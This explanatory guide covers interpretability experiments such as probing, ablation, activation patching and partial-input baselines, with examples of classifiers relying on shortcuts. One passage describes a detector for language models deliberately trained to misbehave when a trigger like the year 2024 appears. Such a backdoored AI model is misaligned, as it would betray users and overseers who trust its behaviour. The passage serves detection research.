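# How to test what a trained model has encoded: ablation, simplified experiments and counterfactual inputs

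## What it means to ask what a model has encoded

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose the examples and the learning procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that developers almost never understand the mechanisms this process produces. A model can therefore give right answers for reasons its developers never intended. Those reasons cannot be determined from its accuracy, so finding them takes experiments.

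Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, a blog post, started from a published example in which an image classifier labelled a photograph "leopard" with high confidence and gave jaguar and cheetah much lower scores. He looked up how the three animals differ. They differ in build, jaw and face, but also in their coats: a jaguar has large rosettes with a black spot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has plain scattered spots. Perhaps, he thought, the classifier went by the coat alone. So he took CaffeNet, a ready-trained image network, and gave it a picture of a sofa upholstered in leopard print. The output was class 290. On WekaDeeplearning4j's *IMAGENET 1000 Class List*, which numbers the categories that such networks choose between, 290 is the jaguar. (The leopard is 288.)

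Khurshudov then tried several commercial services and reported that none of them identified the sofa correctly after he rotated the picture 90 degrees, which he admitted was cheating a bit. He guessed that this was because spots are visible in nearly any photograph of a leopard, whatever its pose, while spotted sofas are very rare. In a collection of 99 leopards and one such sofa, a rule that always answered "leopard" would be wrong 1% of the time. A classifier of this type also has to pick one of its categories, even if none fits well.

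The guess is plausible, but the post does not prove it. Khurshudov did not report how CaffeNet classified the same sofa in plain cloth, so the print is only the most likely cause. Chapman (2025) cites the post along with much later research, and concludes that image classifiers work by checking in parallel for a vast number of simple, shallow patterns. One example is not enough to support that conclusion, and some of the other evidence comes from experiments that set texture against shape, which "Setting two cues against each other" describes. The sofa result is consistent with CaffeNet having learned to identify leopards by their spots, but also with it having learned to do so only when nothing else in the picture outweighs them.

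### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long series of simple sums. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained one small enough to describe in full. Its input is a picture of a handwritten digit, represented by 784 numbers, one for each pixel. These numbers go to 20 units called **neurons**, whose results go to 10 more, whose results go to 10 output neurons, one for each digit. Each of these groups of neurons is a **layer**. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a **weight**, adds up the products and passes on the total, except that the 30 neurons in the middle pass on zero if the total is negative. The network's 15,980 weights stay fixed after training. An **activation** is the value that a neuron, or any other part of the network, computes for a particular input, so it changes from picture to picture.

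**Training** sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. The procedure runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats. Meyes and colleagues trained their network on 60,000 digits, going through the full set 100 times, and it then classified 94.64% of another 10,000 correctly. The **training distribution** is the range of inputs the examples come from, including how often each kind appears. Test examples usually come from the same range, so a rule that works only inside it can still earn an excellent score. An odd input like the sofa can expose such a rule even when a thousand ordinary leopard pictures would not.

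CaffeNet is a convolutional network, so many of its neurons are small filters applied at every position in the picture. A filter that responds to a black spot does so wherever the spot is.

Language models have a different design, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token's position, which every layer updates. This running list is the **residual stream**. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the two main kinds of part that work on it. **Attention heads** mainly carry information from one position to another: each head computes how much weight every position should give to every other, and moves information accordingly. A block of ordinary neurons, usually abbreviated MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

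*stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block*

Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model's final state is the sum of the original input and the output of every head and block in every layer. A researcher can therefore subtract one part's contribution and let the rest of the computation run. But the later parts then receive altered input, so their outputs change too.

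A **component** is any part of a model that a researcher can intervene on in this way, from a single weight to a whole layer. Components rarely match human concepts neatly. Barez and colleagues review findings that single neurons often respond strongly to several unrelated things, so a model may have no neuron that responds only to leopards.

### Present, readable, used

To say that CaffeNet "has encoded" leopard spots could mean any of the following:

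- Spots and the label "leopard" go together in the training photographs.
- Somebody could work out from the network's activations whether a picture contains spots.
- The network's answer depends on the spots.

People easily confuse these claims, but each needs its own kind of evidence. Anyone can check the claim about the photographs by counting, without running the network. That claim gives a reason to suspect that the network relies on spots, but it doesn't show that it does, because photographs of leopards also contain whiskers, tails and branches, and the network might have learned to use any of those instead.

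The standard tool for testing the claim about activations is a **probe**, a small classifier trained to predict a property from another network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. A researcher runs a trained model *f* on a set of inputs *x*, records the activations *f_l(x)* at some layer *l*, and labels each input with the property of interest *z*, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher then trains a classifier *g* to predict *z* from *f_l(x)*, and tests it on examples not used to train it. The weights of *f* stay fixed throughout. If *g* predicts *z* well, the activations contain information about *z* in a form that *g* can extract.

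This procedure doesn't use the model's own output. If we deleted every layer above *l*, the model could no longer answer anything, but the probe would score exactly the same. So a probing score, however high, can't establish by itself that the model uses what the probe finds. Belinkov writes that early work largely assumed that it does.

Readable information is also easy to find in a network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) gives the premise behind probing, which is that a network only transforms the information in its input and adds none. Anything that could be worked out from the input is therefore still available at a given layer unless an earlier step discarded it, and nothing in particular makes a network discard everything it does not need. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted a significant amount of information even from networks with randomised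 weights.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe can detect a property that is useless for the model's task. Their models received two sentences and had to decide whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. From a large collection of such pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They trained one model on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense, where guessing would score 50%. For one model design, the probe scored 82.9% on the model trained on ordinary pairs and 82.8% on the model trained only on past-tense pairs.

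Most of the tense information that the probe could read came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with, which are lists of numbers that earlier training on other text had assigned to each word. When the researchers started with random vectors instead and trained the same design on the full collection, the probe's score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The automatic labelling used to select past-tense pairs matched an established set of tense labels only 89% of the time, so the selected pairs will have included some variation in tense. The models were also older, pre-transformer networks. These limitations still don't justify inferring that a model uses whatever a probe can read from it, because one good counterexample is enough to refute that inference.

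A probe's result is still informative. Belinkov mentions a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which the easier a property was to extract, the more the model's predictions agreed with it. Sometimes it is enough to know that a property can be read from the activations. Barez and colleagues discuss a detector for language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. The detector was a single direction in the activations, and it separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a random triggered input ranks above a random untriggered one. That is good enough for a warning system, but it doesn't show whether the model's misbehaviour depends on the direction that the detector measures.

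The claim that a model uses some information is a claim about what would happen if that information were missing or different. Records of ordinary runs are poor evidence for it, because in ordinary photographs a leopard's spots appear together with the rest of the animal, and so the activations for both appear together too. To test the claim, a researcher has to change only the information in question, hold everything else as steady as possible, and see whether the output changes. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Sharkey and colleagues want probes to be used only to generate hypotheses for interventions to confirm. One such intervention is to erase the information a probe has found and run the model again, as in "Erasing or swapping information inside the network".

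### Where the word "ablation" comes from

The idea of learning what a part does by removing it is much older than neural networks. In a neuroscience ablation study, researchers damage tissue in a controlled way and measure what the animal can no longer do, or what fails to develop. Meyes and colleagues give the example that removing subplate neurons in the visual cortex of cats revealed their role in the development of ocular dominance, the tendency of cells there to respond more to one eye than the other.

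Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into computing in a tutorial on speech-understanding systems, given in 1974 and published in 1975. Engineers had built every component of these systems but could not say how much each one contributed to the result. They could find out by removing a component and measuring the loss in performance, provided that the system degraded gracefully, meaning that it kept working, if less well, with a piece missing. If every removal makes the whole system fail, the failures do not distinguish one component from another.

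Trained neural networks mostly meet this condition. When Meyes and colleagues silenced single neurons in their digit network by setting the incoming weights to zero, accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points in the worst case and by only 1.4 points for another neuron in the same layer.

In many machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" means leaving out one element of a new system's design, such as a type of layer or a training step, then training a fresh model without it and comparing the scores. This measures whether the element helps a model become good at the task. To measure whether a finished model relies on a part, researchers remove the part from that model and do no further training. The two procedures can give opposite results, because a model trained without the part can learn to do the task another way.

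In a second experiment, Meyes and colleagues removed filters from VGG-19, a much larger image network, and accuracy fell. When they trained the damaged network further, it recovered most of the lost accuracy within a single episode of retraining, even in cases where up to 80% of the filters in one layer were gone. This comes close to showing both that the original network relied on those filters, despite the later recovery, and that the task can be done well enough without them. Retraining a damaged network is not quite the same as starting afresh, however, since the surviving weights keep what they had already learned.

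In the broad sense, ablation means removing or neutralising part of an input, a network or a training set to measure what changes. Ablating part of a training set requires training the model again, and the result has to be interpreted with caution.

### Three places to intervene

Somebody who wants to know whether a classifier relies on spots can change the input, for example by showing it the sofa in plain cloth, hiding everything in a photograph except a patch of fur, or painting the spots off a leopard. This needs no access to the inside of the model, so a blogger could test the products of large companies this way. Somebody with access to the weights and activations can also change the network itself, by silencing the filters that respond to spots or inserting activations recorded on a different picture. Real networks and photographs are often too complicated for either method to give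 a clear answer. Researchers then build a simpler case, such as a small model or an artificial dataset in which they control which features occur together, so that they can check an explanation in detail. Even a simple case can be hard to understand. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might do this by adding and carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

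## Stating the hypothesis and choosing controls

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image tagger, gave them. The tagger labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. It labelled the third photograph "beach" and "mammal", but not "cow". A natural hypothesis is that the tagger recognises cows by the grass.

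Three photographs can't settle this, because they also differ in lighting and in the animals' size and pose. The suspicion is also vague. It could mean that the tagger ignores the animal completely, needs both animal and grass, or is merely helped by grass.

### Turning a suspicion into predictions

Each of these readings predicts something different for the four combinations of animal and background. All the numbers in this table are invented. The first four columns of numbers give the probability, in percent, that a classifier assigns to "cow".

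| Hypothesis | Cow, grass | Cow, beach | No cow, grass | No cow, beach | Effect of cow | Effect of grass | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the animal counts | 95 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the grass counts | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Each adds a share | 95 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 95 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 45 | 45 | −90 |
| It takes both | 95 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

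The effect of the cow is the gain from adding a cow, averaged over the two backgrounds. The effect of grass is the gain from replacing beach with grass, averaged over pictures with and without a cow. The **interaction** is the gain from grass in pictures with a cow minus the gain from grass in pictures without one.

All five hypotheses predict 95 for a cow on grass and 5 for an empty beach. Most ordinary photographs fall into those two columns, so the hypotheses can be distinguished only with unusual pictures. The hypotheses in the last three rows also have identical average effects and differ only in the interaction.

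Suppose the experiment then gives these (also invented) results:

| | Grass | Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 97 | 62 |
| No cow | 27 | 2 |

Adding a cow raises the probability by 97 − 27 = 70 points on grass and by 62 − 2 = 60 on a beach, an average of 65. Grass adds 97 − 62 = 35 points with a cow and 27 − 2 = 25 without one, an average of 30. The interaction is 35 − 25 = 10 points. So this classifier relies mainly on the animal. The suspicion about grass had some basis, since grass also raises the probability, but "it recognises cows by the grass" would be a bad summary.

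The four sets of pictures have to match in other respects. If a researcher pastes cut-out cows onto beach backgrounds, the cut edges might confuse the classifier rather than the beach, so the same cut-outs should be pasted onto new grass backgrounds too.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

For their main experiment, Beery and colleagues assembled 57,868 pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that an animal's movement or heat sets off, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the locations. The network named the wrong animal in 19.06% of the pictures taken at those same locations on other days, and in 41.04% of the pictures from nine new locations.

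They then cropped the pictures to a box around the animal and trained another network on the crops. Its error was 8.14% at the familiar locations and 19.56% at the new ones. Cropping cut the gap from 22.0 percentage points to 11.4, as one would expect if the background were part of the problem. But the error at new locations rose from 2.15 times the error at familiar locations to 2.40 times. Whether removing the background helped the network to generalise therefore depends on whether one measures the gap as a difference or a ratio.

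Beery and colleagues also checked some rival explanations. The overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and new locations, so it probably does not account for the gap. Having too few pictures of each place was not the whole problem either, since accuracy on crops from new places rose only from 80.6% with a quarter of the pictures from each training location to 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. The gap could still come from the different camera, angle and lighting at a new location, or from the background, because a box around a coyote still contains some of the ground it is standing on. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes the loss of accuracy in new regions both to changed backgrounds and to species that were not in the training pictures.

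### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Researchers also need to distinguish three kinds of claim about a part of a network. A part is **necessary** for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour. It is **sufficient** if the behaviour survives when only that part is left working. It is **specific** to the behaviour if removing it damages that behaviour more than others.

| Claim | Test that can support it | Result to look for |
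|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | Train a probe on them | The probe beats the same probe on an untrained network |
| The output depends on a cue in the input | Change only that cue | The output changes |
| The part is necessary | Ablate the part and leave the rest | The behaviour suffers more than after ablating random parts of the same size |
| The part is sufficient | Ablate everything else | The behaviour survives |
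| The part is specific | Ablate the part and measure several behaviours | This behaviour suffers more than the others |

Researchers often test necessity and sufficiency by **activation patching**, which means running a network on one input while inserting activations recorded on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two directions. **Noising** inserts an activation from an altered input into a run on the normal input. If the right answer disappears, the original activation was necessary. **Denoising** inserts an activation from the normal input into a run on the altered one. If the right answer returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) makes the same distinction and uses noising by default.

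The two tests can disagree, depending on whether a behaviour needs both components or just one, as in the cow table. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine components A and B that feed a third, C. If C needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If C needs only one, corrupting A does nothing because B still works, while restoring A is enough to bring the behaviour back. In this second case, a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

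Denoising also supports a weaker claim than the word "sufficient" suggests. In another of their imagined examples, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings "Prize" back, but only because the researcher recorded that activation after the head had copied "Nobel". The neuron could not do the task without the head. The section "Running a part of the network on its own" covers the stricter test, which removes everything else, and measurements from 2026 of how specific such parts are.

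How specific a test is depends heavily on what the researcher changes. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a network needs information about the language of the sentence, the kind of answer required (a location) and the landmark. Setting an activation to zero could change the answer by removing any of this information. Replacing the activation with the one from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of answer the same. If the answer then moves towards "Paris", that part of the network has something to do with the landmark.

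### Choosing a measure

The invented classifier above answers "cow" whenever it gives that label a probability above 50%. If every picture in a cell gets the probability shown, the classifier's accuracy is 100% on both grass and beaches. A researcher who measured only accuracy would therefore report that the background has no effect, even though the beach background lowered the probability of "cow" from 97% to 62%.

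Probability can mislead too, and to see why one has to look at the **logits**, the raw scores that a network computes for each possible answer. A final step turns them into probabilities:

*probability of an answer = e^(its logit) ÷ the sum of e^(logit) over all the answers*

Only the differences between logits matter here, since adding 1 to all of them changes nothing. With just two answers, a logit difference of 0 means 50%, a difference of 3.5 means 97%, and −4 means 2%. The same four cells then look like this on three measures:

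| Measure | Cow, grass | Cow, beach | No cow, grass | No cow, beach | Effect of grass with cow | Effect of grass without cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "cow" (%) | 97 | 62 | 27 | 2 | 35 | 25 |
| Logit of "cow" minus logit of "not cow" | 3.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −4 | 3 | 3 |

The 10-point interaction disappears on the new scale. It arose because the same influence changes a probability less when the probability is near 0% or 100%. Stronger interactions remain. For example, if grass makes no difference when there is a cow but a large difference when there isn't, that is true on both scales.

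Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most. Components of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can easily change the logit difference by a fixed amount, but not the probability. They note that adding 2 to a logit might raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a case where the choice of metric changed the result. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, can complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified two attention heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", restored the original output of one head at a time, and flagged any head whose effect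 was more than two standard deviations from the average. The changed input left the original answer with a probability of only about 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by no more than that. One of the two harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to be flagged, but both heads were flagged when the effect was measured by logit difference.

Taking the difference between the two answers' logits also cancels out any effect that is the same for both. A head that raises the logits of all names equally would make "Mary" more probable, but it wouldn't affect whether the network favors "Mary" over "John". Zhang and Nanda argue that such a head should not count as part of the mechanism for selecting between the two names.

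The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when an intervention damages the network. Suppose the altered input gives the right answer a logit of 2 and the wrong answer 6, a difference of −4. If the damage lowers both logits to 1, the difference rises to 0, which looks like a partial recovery. Looking at the two logits separately avoids this mistake. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since each takes little extra computation once the network has run. They consider accuracy a reasonable measure for the final check on a finished explanation, which tests whether the model still gets the answer right.

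### Random parts, repeated training and fixed plans

Suppose removing ten chosen attention heads lowers accuracy on a task by 30 points, but removing ten random heads lowers it by 28. The first result is then little evidence that the chosen heads are special. The control is to ablate many random sets of the same size and see where the chosen set falls among them. One random set is not enough, because single neurons can differ greatly in importance, as they did in the digit network of Meyes and colleagues. The random parts should also be of the same type and from the same layers as the chosen ones. In GPT-2, for example, the first MLP block strongly influences the output whatever the task, so almost any other part would look unimportant by comparison.

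Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, used similar controls for ablating inputs. In tables of data, such as records of credit applicants, they replaced the columns one by one, starting with those that an explanation method ranked as most important. For comparison, they also replaced columns in random order. They added four columns of random numbers, because any real column ranked below these is probably unimportant. They also trained a model on shuffled labels, from which it could learn nothing useful. If the ablated model scored worse than this one, they suspected that the altered inputs had become too strange for it and that the drop in score no longer measured lost information. A test that changes the rules of a task also needs a check that the model can follow the new rules, which "Changing the rules of a familiar task" covers.

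Training with a different **seed** (the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices) can produce a network that solves the task differently. A claim about what this kind of training produces therefore requires several networks trained from different seeds, because even a thousand ablations of one network support a claim only about that network.

It also helps to write down the part of the model to be tested, the measure, the comparison and the rules for excluding data before seeing the results. Three measures, four ways of ablating and five sets of inputs make sixty possible analyses, and one of them may well look good by chance. Exploration is still legitimate. Heimersheim and Nanda separate exploratory experiments, which search through components for candidates, from confirmatory ones, which test a proposed explanation. They want a wider range of inputs for confirmatory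 experiments. An exploratory search also needs a correction for the number of components tested. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so even if none of them mattered, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about seven.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations. They had tested many places and deliberately had not corrected for the number of tests.

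Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same trouble. They collect reports of methods that gave plausible findings on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing:

- feature attribution, which marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered;
- probes;
- sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label;
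- searches for **circuits**, subsets of components claimed to carry out a particular behaviour;
- causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm.

The last two involve interventions, so intervening is no protection by itself.

Their first remedy is to run the whole method again on many randomised copies of the network and compare the scores:

*p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)*

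A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even 20 can be enough to pass the usual 5% threshold.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on BERT, a language model from Google, using 100 randomised copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. The comparison measures how much training added, and much of the information is already in the vectors for individual words and remains after they pass through random layers.

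Some findings hold up against a randomised control. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes could partly predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The researchers compared the trained model with a copy that kept its word vectors but had the rest randomised, a tougher control than randomising everything. Probes still did clearly better on the trained model's final layers.

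Méloux and colleagues call this test a low bar, because it can't distinguish between explanations that fit the trained network equally well. Their smallest example has an input X that is either 0 or 1, two components A and B that each copy it, and an output that is 1 if either component is 1. Either component reproduces the behaviour when the other is ablated, so "only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all pass the test of sufficiency. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B. Further interventions can rule out both of these explanations. If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that only B matters predicts 0. Setting B to 1 while X is 0 rules out the explanation that only A matters in the same way.

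In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state which behaviour, inputs and interventions an explanation is supposed to cover, and to report how much the result varies with random seeds and data. If several explanations still fit the results, they ask researchers to publish all of them.

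## Hiding part of the input

One of the simplest interventions is to hide something that a task should require and see how well a model does without it. In natural language inference, the sentence-pair task from the experiment on tense, the first sentence is the **premise** and the second is the **hypothesis**. The label is entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral (neither). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to work out the label. If a model that sees only hypotheses does better than guessing, the hypotheses must contain clues to the labels.

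The score without the hidden information is a **partial-input baseline**. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give the procedure:

1. Choose the part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every example in the training set and the test set down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

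The next step is to compare the result with guessing and with the score on the full input. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained hypothesis-only models on ten collections of sentence pairs. On one collection, ADD-1, the model got 85.27% right, the same score as always giving the most common label. The full-input score matters because a small gap between the two scores can mean either that the hypotheses reveal the label or that the model does poorly even with both sentences. In the second round of *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a deliberately difficult collection, the language model RoBERTa scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with the hypothesis alone. The gap was small because the pairs were too hard for the model even with both sentences, not because the hypotheses revealed much about the label.

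A researcher can also hide part of the input from an existing model, without training it further, to test whether it can do the task without that part. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) mentions a cancer classifier that turned out to rely on rulers, which were in the photographs because dermatologists had already suspected cancer. Suppose somebody covers the lesion in every photograph. If a new model trained on the covered photographs can still identify the cancers, the dataset contains a **shortcut**, a cue that goes with the right answer but is not what the task is about. The original classifier may still have learned to use the lesions, since they were visible in the photographs it was trained on. If it can identify the cancers in the covered photographs without further training, it can do so without the lesions. If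 it fails, either it needed the lesions or the patches confused it.

### Clues in the hypothesis

The Stanford Natural Language Inference collection (SNLI) contains 570,000 pairs of sentences. Its makers showed online workers photo captions and asked them to write three hypotheses for each, one per label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label.

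The clues came from the workers' habits. Adding a negation is an easy way to write a false hypothesis, so "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. So did "sleeping", which is incompatible with nearly anything a caption might describe, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Workers often made true hypotheses vague by using words like "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of a true hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors." Workers also lengthened neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose.

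Gururangan and colleagues also retrained three strong models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the others, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but pairs that can be guessed from the hypothesis alone may also be easy to label after reading the premise. Deleting the easy pairs can replace old clues with new ones. Without the contradictions that contain "no", the word would appear mostly under the other two labels and become a clue to those.

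The hypothesis-only models that Poliak and colleagues trained did better than always guessing the most common label on six of their ten collections. On SPR, the model scored 86.57%, higher than the best published result from models that could read the premise, 80.6%. On the other four collections, the model gave every pair the most common label. Those four have 10,000 pairs or fewer and the other six have at least 25,000, so the model may have had too little to learn from. An earlier study cited by Gururangan and colleagues had found that in SICK, one of the four, negation and the overlap in wording between the two sentences predict the labels well.

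### When a baseline fails

A hypothesis-only model can't detect overlap between two sentences, however much data it has. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case of this problem. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and the two together determined the label:

| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
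| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so a model that learns only one of the code words can only guess, while a model that sees both can score 100% by memorising nine combinations. In the terms of the cow table, neither word has an effect of its own, and only their interaction determines the label.

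SNLI contains milder cases. A classifier based on BERT scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%, solving 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". The new model correctly answered "contradiction", and the most similar training examples had people smiling at cameras. A hypothesis-only baseline does not detect this pattern. Feng and colleagues treat it as a shortcut, since nobody would think that the word "camera" contradicts crying, though one could also call it a sensible guess about photographs.

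### When a baseline succeeds

A high score on partial input doesn't show that a model trained on the full input relies on the same clues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the model to a human learner. Someone who never sees the premises has to rely on clues in the hypotheses to do well, but the same person might learn to do the task properly if given both sentences.

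To test this, they took 300 SNLI pairs that a simpler model had labelled correctly, using either the hypothesis alone or word counts. They rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, without changing the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she walks an ox through a green field. In the new premise, she sits on an ox in the middle of the Sahara. A model that ignored the premises would keep its old answers and get the new pairs wrong.

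RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, labelled about 73% of the rewritten pairs correctly. A word-counting model that was also given both sentences scored only 16%, so the new premises hadn't introduced an obvious clue. The title still overstates the result a little, because RoBERTa scored 91% on ordinary test pairs but only 42% on the pairs that had changed from neutral to entailment. Clues in some of the hypotheses probably did outweigh the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger say that the model overcame the clues in many cases but not all.

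One test keeps the suspected cue and changes everything that should affect the answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes the reverse test, for models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. The researcher moves a cue within the record of the work, leaves the error where it was, and checks whether the model changes its answer.

### Backgrounds without objects

The same kind of test can be done with pictures, for example by hiding a cow and keeping the grass around it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, and hid the objects. Networks trained only on the backgrounds classified about 40–50% of the pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds contain a lot of information about the class.

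Ordinary networks differ in how much they use the background. Five networks trained on all of ImageNet, with the objects in place, scored between 11.9% and 20.7% when tested on backgrounds alone. Five others, trained on ordinary pictures from only the nine classes, scored between 41.5% and 45.7%. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the full ImageNet's finer categories or larger number of pictures explained the difference, and found no evidence for either.

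Networks in the first group may still use backgrounds despite their low scores. One of them, EfficientNet-b0, scored 11.9% on backgrounds alone, hardly better than guessing. But when the researchers cut objects out and pasted them onto other backgrounds, it scored 79.7% if the new background came from a picture of the same class and 67.8% if it came from a random class. Both sets of pictures have pasted edges, so the 11.9-point difference comes from the background, which the network used when there was also an object to recognise.

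The way of hiding the object matters too. A black rectangle leaves its size and proportions visible, and a black silhouette of a bird is still recognisably a bird. Xiao and colleagues used both, but they also made a version in which copies of the surrounding background fill the rectangle, and the scores for the ordinary networks above come from that version. (Researchers also mask the background and keep the object, for instance in pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, as in "Showing a model what contradicts its expectations".)

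### Removing and retraining

Masking part of a picture removes information, but it also makes the picture unlike anything in the training set, and either effect may lower a network's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with an average colour. A network that had scored 76.68% on intact pictures scored 0.5% on these. New networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way scored 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, in a form that the first network had not been trained to use.

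Their remedy, **remove-and-retrain**, tests methods that rank pixels by importance. They replace the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test picture, train five new networks on the modified pictures, and measure the accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after replacing the same number of random pixels, the highest-ranked pixels were more informative than random ones. Many popular ranking methods did no better than random.

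An artificial example shows why retraining helps. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 columns, of which only four carried information about the answer, and used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless columns first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they replaced those columns, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until they had replaced all 12.

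The drawback is that the final test is on a different model, which may have learned to do the task another way, as a damaged network can after retraining. If the new model uses whiskers to recognise a leopard whose spots are hidden, its accuracy stays high even though the original model needed the spots. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant cues. They remove pixels in stages, hoping to see accuracy drop suddenly when the last redundant pixels are gone. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the related point that the method mainly identifies key features of the dataset. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the method is also persistently biased towards blurry importance maps.

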